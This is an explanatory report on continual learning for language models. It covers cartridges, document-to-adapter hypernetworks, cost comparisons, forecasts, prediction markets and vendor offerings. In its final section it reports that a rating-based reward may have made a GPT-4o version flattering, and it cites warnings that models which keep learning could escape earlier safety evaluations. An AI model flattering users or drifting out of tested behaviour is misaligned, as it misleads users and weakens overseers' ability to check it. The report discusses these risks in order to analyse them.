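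The price of cached text differs greatly between providers and has fallen fast. The company's text would cost $100,000 a month on GPT-6 Astra, and would have cost the same on Claude Fable 5 at Anthropic's price of $1 per million cached tokens. Anthropic cut that price to $0.25 with Fable 5.1, according to eesel AI's *Claude Fable 5.1 pricing*, and cut it again with Fable 5.2. Training hasn't become cheaper in the same way. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) reports that in July Thinking Machines raised the price of training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on its Tinker service from $0.40 to $0.44 per million tokens. List prices are only a rough guide to a provider's costs, but they are what a customer choosing between text and an adapter pays.

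### Compact caches for a document collection

A cartridge is a middle course between text and changed weights. It is a short KV cache that a developer trains to stand in for a long text. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, start with the cache for the first part of the text. The model then reads the text in chunks $c$ and writes itself practice conversations $x$ about each one. Training adjusts only the cache $Z$, reducing

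$$\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c \oplus x)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta,Z}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

so that the model with the cartridge predicts the same next tokens as the model with the text. The weights $\theta$ don't change, and ordinary serving software can load the cartridge like any other stored cache.

On tests with long documents, cartridges matched the quality of putting the full text in the prompt while using 38.6 times less memory, which allowed 26.4 times the throughput. Cartridges can also hold texts that are too long for a prompt. One covered a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with few written sources, for a model limited to 128,000 tokens. With it, the model scored 11 points higher on a translation measure than with the first 130,000 tokens of the book in its prompt.

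Cartridges also damaged unrelated abilities less than LoRA did. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 54.7% to 45.3% as the LoRA adapter grew to about 1 gigabyte, but was 54.3% with a cartridge of similar size. This is probably because the model can attend only weakly to a cartridge that is irrelevant to the question, while an adapter alters the processing of every token.

Training a cartridge for an 8-billion-parameter model took about 30 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, which would cost only $36 even at Ornn's price for the newer B200. But cached text is also cheap for small models. OpenAI charges $0.025 per million cached tokens for GPT-4.1 nano, so 100,000 tokens cost a quarter of a cent per request, and the cartridge would need about 14,000 requests to pay for itself. A cartridge therefore suits a company manual better than one person's changing notes.

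It is less clear whether a service can keep adding cartridges as it learns. Eyuboglu and colleagues joined pairs of separately trained cartridges, each for one company's annual report, and the model could answer questions that needed both reports. But when Hardalov and colleagues loaded cartridges for 20 patient records together, accuracy fell to 26.0%, from 73.6% with only the right patient's cartridge. The model scored 37.5% with no record at all.

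Training the cartridges together, with other patients' cartridges sometimes loaded as distractions, raised accuracy to 77.8% with all 20 loaded. This fixes the problem for a collection that is complete from the start, but a service that learns every day would have to test whether it can add a cartridge without retraining the old ones.

How far text can be compressed depends on what it contains. For technical support notes, cartridges a hundredth as long as the text lost nothing. For company accounts full of tables, accuracy was 66.8% with the text, 62.7% with cartridges half as long and 23.0% with cartridges a hundredth as long. Cartridges are also less open to inspection than notes, and Hardalov and colleagues warn that private information in cartridges may be hard to audit or remove.

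### Turning a document into an adapter in one pass

Training a cartridge or an adapter for every new document takes time. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of it with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. After being trained once on a large collection of documents with questions and answers, the hypernetwork reads a new document and produces a rank-8 adapter in less than a second. Ordinary training on the document took 40 seconds when the exact test question was known in advance and over 100 seconds when it wasn't.

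On a test of short factual questions, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with the adapter and no text reached 82.5% of the score it got by reading the passage. That is impressive for a method this fast, but the remaining errors matter if the adapter is to serve as a memory. Derehag (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis*, looked at questions that the model could answer from the text but got wrong with the adapter. In 46% of them, the model gave the answer to a different question about the same passage, apparently because the adapter had stored the facts without reliably linking each one to the question it answered.

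Several documents together cause a worse problem. For $K$ documents, the method adds all the adapters to the layer's output:

$$h = Wx + \sum_{d=1}^{K} B_dA_dx.$$

Every document contributes to the sum, even if it is irrelevant to the question, whereas a model reading text can give an irrelevant passage almost no weight. Derehag scored how closely the Gemma model's answers matched the correct wording, from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.87 with eight documents as text, 0.74 with only the relevant adapter, and 0.20 with all eight adapters. Shrinking each adapter before adding them raised the last score only to 0.30.

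Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Merger*, point out that storing an adapter for each document may become unsustainable when documents keep arriving. They instead combine the hypernetwork's intermediate results and generate one fixed-size adapter from them. This worked better than merging finished adapters, but the fixed size limits how much the adapter can hold as the collection grows.

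### Text and adapters on the same user histories

Few studies compare what a system learns over time by storing text with what it learns by updating its weights. According to AI Engineer's *Continual Learning*, the first version of Continual Learning Bench, which tests this kind of learning, covered only methods such as saved conversations, retrieved memories and notepads.

Derehag's study includes one of the most direct comparisons. He works at Midbrain, which builds memory software for AI agents. The company wanted to know whether adapters could replace some of the text the software uses. The software turns a user's history into a short summary, which it adds to most requests, and separate episodes, which it retrieves when they seem relevant. Derehag gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model histories of about 32,000 tokens and asked four-option multiple-choice questions about preferences that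 users had implied but not stated. Guessing would score about 25%.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Tokens of text |
|---|---|---|
| Full history as text | 36.4% | 31,847 |
| Episodes only | 37.6% | 8,736 |
| Episodes and summary as text | 39.0% | 10,159 |
| Episodes as text, summary as one adapter | 39.1% | 8,736 |
| Episodes as text, summary as several adapters added together | 27.4% | 8,736 |
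| The same adapters, each shrunk first | 38.7% | 8,736 |

A single adapter did as well as the text summary it replaced. But the summary added only about 1.5 points in either form, so the test was unlikely to reveal a difference between them. The test also measured memory only once, after the whole history, and didn't check whether the adapter could absorb later changes.

The adapter removed only 14% of the text because the episodes stayed in the prompt. If the company in the earlier table could replace only 14% of its text, a $6,400 adapter would save it $2,800 a month.

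The gain in speed was also uncertain. In a separate test on one GPU, with four documents per user, the Qwen model with adapters ran at 0.80 times the speed of the model with text when serving one user, and at 1.66 times when serving 16. For the smaller Gemma model, the ratio rose from 0.83 to 1.09. The model with text had to reprocess its documents for every request, so caching them would reduce or eliminate the adapters' speed advantage. Derehag found little evidence that Doc-to-LoRA was a compelling replacement for text, and suggested learning from interactions in which the model uses a memory.

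### Is a general model more expensive to teach?

O'Neill and Partridge (2026), in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era*, argue that text alone isn't enough to store what a model learns, and that lasting lessons are best kept in narrow models. They work at Baseten, which sells model serving and says it is building for a world of thousands of specialised models, so the conclusion suits their employer.

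They object to text because the KV cache grows with every token until it takes up more memory than the weights. This is true but depends on the model. By Eyuboglu and colleagues' figures, the cache for a 128,000-token prompt takes 84 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 140 gigabytes for the weights. Two users with prompts of that length would need 168 gigabytes of cache, which is more than the weights take.

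The argument against general models starts from the researcher Beren Millidge's idea that a memory points to patterns the network uses for many purposes, and doesn't itself contain everything needed to recall it. Suppose one part of a network learns to send a certain signal for danger and another part learns to respond to it. If training changes the signal, the second part still responds to the old one. O'Neill and Partridge conclude that "the cost of continual learning scales with generality", because a more general model has more such connections to break than one that handles only insurance claims. They expect thousands and eventually millions of specialised models, with a routing model that sends each request to the right one.

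The evidence on forgetting supports part of this. A law firm might not notice that the Thomson model got worse at coding, but users of a general assistant would notice a similar loss. Composer, the clearest example of a model that routinely learns from use, is also specialized.

O'Neill and Partridge also claim, without offering measurements, that the overhead grows faster than a model's scope. Arithmetic suggests that whether it does depends on how the developer organises updates. Suppose a general model covers 100 fields, and each field produces one batch of lessons a week. If the developer trains on the batches one at a time and tests every field after each, it runs 10,000 field tests a week, compared with 100 for a hundred specialist models each tested only on its own field. If the developer combines the batches into one weekly update, the general model also needs 100 tests, but a failure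 is harder to trace to its cause.

Specialist models also have to learn common lessons separately. The programmer's warning about floating point would help models for accounting, insurance and online shops, but a shared model needs to learn it only once. Specialists also still depend on general models. Cursor built Composer on Kimi K2.5, for example, and a company with a hundred specialists would have to retrain and retest all of them to benefit from a better base model.

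O'Neill and Partridge regard learning for a single well-defined task, such as summarising documents, as essentially solved. For them, the hard case is a model that must work like an employee, following an instruction from then on after hearing it once. But a written note handles many such instructions well without changing what else the model knows. A general model with notes for each user therefore competes seriously with their specialist models when the lesson can be written down. The case for specialist models is stronger for skills that can only be learned through practice, in fields with enough traffic to pay for the training and tests.

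## When do researchers and companies expect routine learning after release?

Published forecasts for routine learning after release range from 2026 to about 2035. Much of the spread exists because forecasters mean different things by "continual learning": a shared model that learns from everyone's use, a private model that learns about one company, or a memory system around fixed weights. Most forecasters don't specify which they mean, and hardly any allow time for testing.

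### Why some people expected it in 2026

In August 2025, Dario Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, later predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In Transformer's account of their remarks, neither man said where a model would store what it learned or how anyone would check that the problem was solved.

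A more detailed argument for an early date is that models have a continual learning overhang, meaning ability they already have but can't use until someone finds a missing method. Models store a vast amount in their weights and learn quickly from examples in a prompt, but nothing they learn from a prompt passes into the weights. A method for transferring it could improve models suddenly, without a larger model or a longer training run. On this view, the first updates would probably go to a shared model, because giving customers private weights splits their requests into smaller batches. Companies might then pay for checkpoints trained on their own code and documents.

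The evidence comes mostly from two Google designs. Titans adds a small memory module whose weights change when the input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. HOPE updates some layers often and others rarely. In one test, researchers gave a Llama 3 model HOPE's memory layers and had it learn two little-documented languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An ordinary model learning from its prompt lost much of the first language when it learned the second. The version with three update speeds did almost as well as a model that had learned only one language.

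Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that HOPE was not a breakthrough and probably just made the model forget a little less. People still have to prepare the data and decide which parts of the model learn and when. Ali Behrouz, HOPE's lead author, also doubted that it was enough. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought the field was three to five big papers away, an estimate that doesn't specify a date. The overhang argument explains why progress could be abrupt, but it gives little reason to expect the missing advance in any particular year.

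### Patel's case that learning is the bottleneck

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Reiner Pope about serving costs, has made the best-known case for a later date. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he described spending over a hundred hours on AI tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at this work, and his main complaint was that they didn't improve over time as a human assistant would. The learning he wanted was specific to one job, so a shared model could not easily supply it.

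Patel (2025) noted in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies pay other firms to create practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this effort would be pointless if a model could soon learn on the job as people do. The narrated version of the essay, *What are we scaling?* (2025), puts human-level continual learning five to ten years away, between late 2030 and late 2035.

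Remarks attributed to Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, support Patel's facts but weaken his conclusion. In a transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting, published by The Low Down, Liang says half of DeepSeek's core researchers are labelling data, and that building general intelligence by hand yields too little for the effort. But he also says research on continual learning needs ideas more than GPUs or full-time staff. A company that believed a breakthrough was close could therefore still spend nearly all its money on teaching separate skills, partly because it needs something to sell in the meantime.

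Patel's latest version, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), focuses on how much data a model needs. Developers can have a thousand agents attempt the same programming task, each with an identical copy of the code. But they can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, and a court case or an election happens only once. For such work, a model has to learn from a few real attempts, whose results may take months to arrive.

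Models can learn from a few examples in a prompt, but at a high cost in memory. For each token it reads, Llama 3 70B adds 320 kilobytes to its KV cache. Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens left far less room for each one:

$$\frac{70 \times 10^9 \text{ weights} \times 16 \text{ bits}}{15 \times 10^{12} \text{ tokens}} \approx 0.075 \text{ bits per token}.$$

The cache therefore takes up about 35 million times as much space per token. This ratio measures only storage, and most of the cache from a week's work isn't worth remembering. But it is why Patel thinks lessons must eventually go into the weights, where training needs many more examples. Patel says the online learning that companies have shipped so far applies the same lesson to all users. His example is Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, which uses over 400 million requests a day to learn which edits people accept.

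He sees two possible solutions. One is to apply self-distillation to what the model learned during a session. The other, which he calls dreaming, is more speculative. The model would build a simulation of a user's work and practise in it. EfficientZero, an earlier system, could probably beat a novice at an unfamiliar Atari game after two hours of play each, because it also played dozens of imagined games for every real step.

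Patel then describes a scenario for the end of 2027, without giving a probability. An agent works beside someone for a week within a single context and gets a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the shared base model absorbs what the agent learned, so other users benefit too. This scenario is compatible with his earlier range, because a model could learn this way long before it learned as well as a person.

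Both methods have problems. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on repeated self-distillation, a model lost most of its gains in mathematics by the end of a four-task sequence. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed have a more basic objection to simulated practice. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, and they call synthetic data "a big mistake". Training a model on one company's week of work would also raise a confidentiality problem if competitors used the same model.

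*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, accepts that scarce data will slow AI progress but argues that progress could still accelerate rapidly. It suggests that AI systems might themselves discover a learning algorithm that needs few examples. Forethought expects such an algorithm to work outside the data centre too, just as human learning evolved for hunting but can cope with string theory. Its disagreement with Patel is partly about whether practice on replayable tasks is enough to find that algorithm, and neither side has a decisive experiment.

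### Could a longer context make weight updates unnecessary?

By February 2026 Amodei was less sure that the problem needed solving. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that broad training and a context of a million tokens might be enough, and that the obstacle to longer contexts was the cost of running the model. The weights would then stay fixed, and the model would learn afresh in each session. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI similarly expected that larger systems would come to look as if they learned like people. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observes that the field now largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context.

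Patel describes the case for long contexts. If a new employee takes six months to become useful, perhaps a model could be given six months of experience in its prompt. Whether that fits depends on what the experience includes. At 10,000 tokens of messages and documents a day, 125 working days come to 1.25 million tokens, slightly more than the million that Anthropic's recent models accept. But Patel notes that an hour of video takes about a million tokens. Eight hours of screen recording a day would come to a billion tokens over the same period, a thousand times the limit, and would require a cache of 320 terabytes for a model like Llama 3 70B.

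Patel also quotes Amodei's suggestion that models get worse with long prompts because developers train them on shorter ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skills learned on short tasks don't extend to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. A simpler reading is that developers should train on longer prompts, which would be expensive but need no new discovery.

His better argument is that serving users takes 30 to 50% of an AI company's computing power, by his estimate, yet almost nothing the models learn there improves the next session. Longer contexts don't change that. This is a reason to update a shared model, but it doesn't show that each user needs private weights.

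Saved text may already be good enough for the kind of private help Patel first wanted. A sponsor's message published with *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes how his team uses an agent called Grok Bot. The agent reads transcripts, suggests edits based on a file of his preferences and proposes clips, a job that had frustrated him in 2025. An advertisement is poor evidence of the agent's quality, but this one does describe a method that relies on saved text.

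### What prediction markets measure

The most precise public question is Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028?* Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money, and LMArena ranks models by users' votes. In May 2026 the market price implied a 57% chance of this happening before 1 January 2028. To qualify, the learning must be available to ordinary users, happen automatically during or after their sessions, and build on earlier updates. Memory systems and weekly batch training don't count.

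These rules exclude some sensible designs. A provider that rebuilt each user's adapter from the original weights every night, to avoid accumulated damage, would fail because its updates wouldn't build on one another. A flagship model that learned from everyone's use once a week would also fail, although it could meet the looser weekly standard for routine learning. Composer's five-hour cycle is borderline on timing, but Composer is a specialised coding model.

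Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2027?* stood at 25% in March 2026. Its detailed rules mistakenly repeat the 2028 deadline, so traders may have had either date in mind. Only about three people had traded on it, compared with a dozen on the other question, so neither price is strong evidence.

Other forecasting questions could be met without any change to a model's weights. Manifold's *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?* requires a conceptual advance in learning from context, and was at 40% in October 2025. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* covers whether a model can remember facts or skills over a long period as a human does. One trader complained that a proposed benchmark reported rewards and costs but set no score for counting continual learning as achieved.

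### What companies were selling in late 2026

Thinking Machines sells a service for changing a model's weights, but the customer has to run the training. *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (November 2026) describes how the forecasting company Mantic used this service, Tinker, to train an agent from a model called Inkling 2 Small. The agent was roughly as accurate as Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort and cost a fifteenth as much per forecast. Mantic prepared the questions and training environment itself. The result is a good argument for specialised models, but the agent doesn't learn automatically from its users.

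OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform, and it hasn't indicated that its regular updates to "chat-latest" will come from what the model learns in use. Google lets customers train adapters for Gemini, but Manifold's question excludes these because the customer has to start each training job. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has mentioned Titans as a possible part of future Gemini models, which doesn't amount to a product plan.

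Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind their algorithm. For now this is a research ambition, and he was speaking on a podcast hosted by a venture capital firm, where founders have a reason to make their goals sound achievable.

Continual learning is also a research goal for DeepSeek. In the transcript, Liang says that nobody in the world has found a method that really works, and he gives no date when investors ask for one. He wants to solve it first because it would speed up DeepSeek's own research. *DeepSeeks Plan for AGI is the Costco Hot Dog*, a commentary on the transcript, describes his goal as a model that joins a company and learns about it for two months like a new employee, which would mean a variant for each organisation.

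The transcript's authenticity is uncertain. Fortune (2026) carried a July report that Bloomberg hadn't verified it and that DeepSeek had paused a new funding deal partly because online accounts of Liang's comments had frustrated him. According to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026), a Chinese newspaper said an institution involved in the investment had verified the transcript, but DeepSeek had not confirmed it.

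### Did continual learning arrive in 2026?

The answer depends mainly on whether frequent updates to one shared product count:

| What counts as continual learning | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Saved notes and retrieval, with fixed weights | In common use |
| Training a specialised model when the customer asks | On sale |
| Frequent updates from use to one shared, specialised model | Cursor was doing this with Composer by March |
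| Weekly updates from use to a shared flagship model | Claimed for Grok 4.20, but without proof that the weights changed |
| Automatic, cumulative updates to each user's weights on a leading model | No known public example |

Douglas's prediction looks wrong if it meant that leading general models would keep learning in their weights after release, since even Anthropic's models don't. In September, Patel asked three researchers what technical obstacle could leave the world without superintelligence in 2036. Beren Millidge, now chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, named poor generalisation combined with unsolved continual learning, though he thought it unlikely that models would keep failing to generalise. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, agreed with him, which suggests that neither considers continual learning solved.

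Douglas could still defend a looser reading of his forecast, because memory and long contexts improved and he didn't specify how to test it. One online forecaster made a bolder prediction that is easier to judge, that a small model as capable as GPT-4 would be constantly updating its weights by 1 February 2026. In late January, the publication Transformer still described continual learning as unsolved, and HOPE, the best-known demonstration, was far smaller than a leading model.

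### The time that forecasts leave out for testing

In Patel's scenario for 2027, a thumbs up changes the base model without any test in between. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o illustrates the risk, because a reward based on the same kind of rating may have contributed to the flattery. Under the EU's Code of Practice, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks, and even weekly updates would produce four new versions in that time. Manifold's rules don't require a safety review either, but a provider may well want one before offering the feature to the public.

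Researchers have warned about the risks of learning after release without predicting when it will become routine. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference keynote, warned that many methods for evaluating and aligning models assume a single base model that doesn't change. At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. Lambert warned that a fast, personalised feedback loop to a company-owned AI system could have dystopian results, and said he would rather companies didn't offer continual learning to the public under their present incentives.

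Amodei has gone furthest in connecting the forecast with safety. In February 2026 he suggested that preventing AI systems from learning continually might be one way to make them safe. He doubted that countries would agree on such a barrier, but thought the idea was at least not "dead on arrival".
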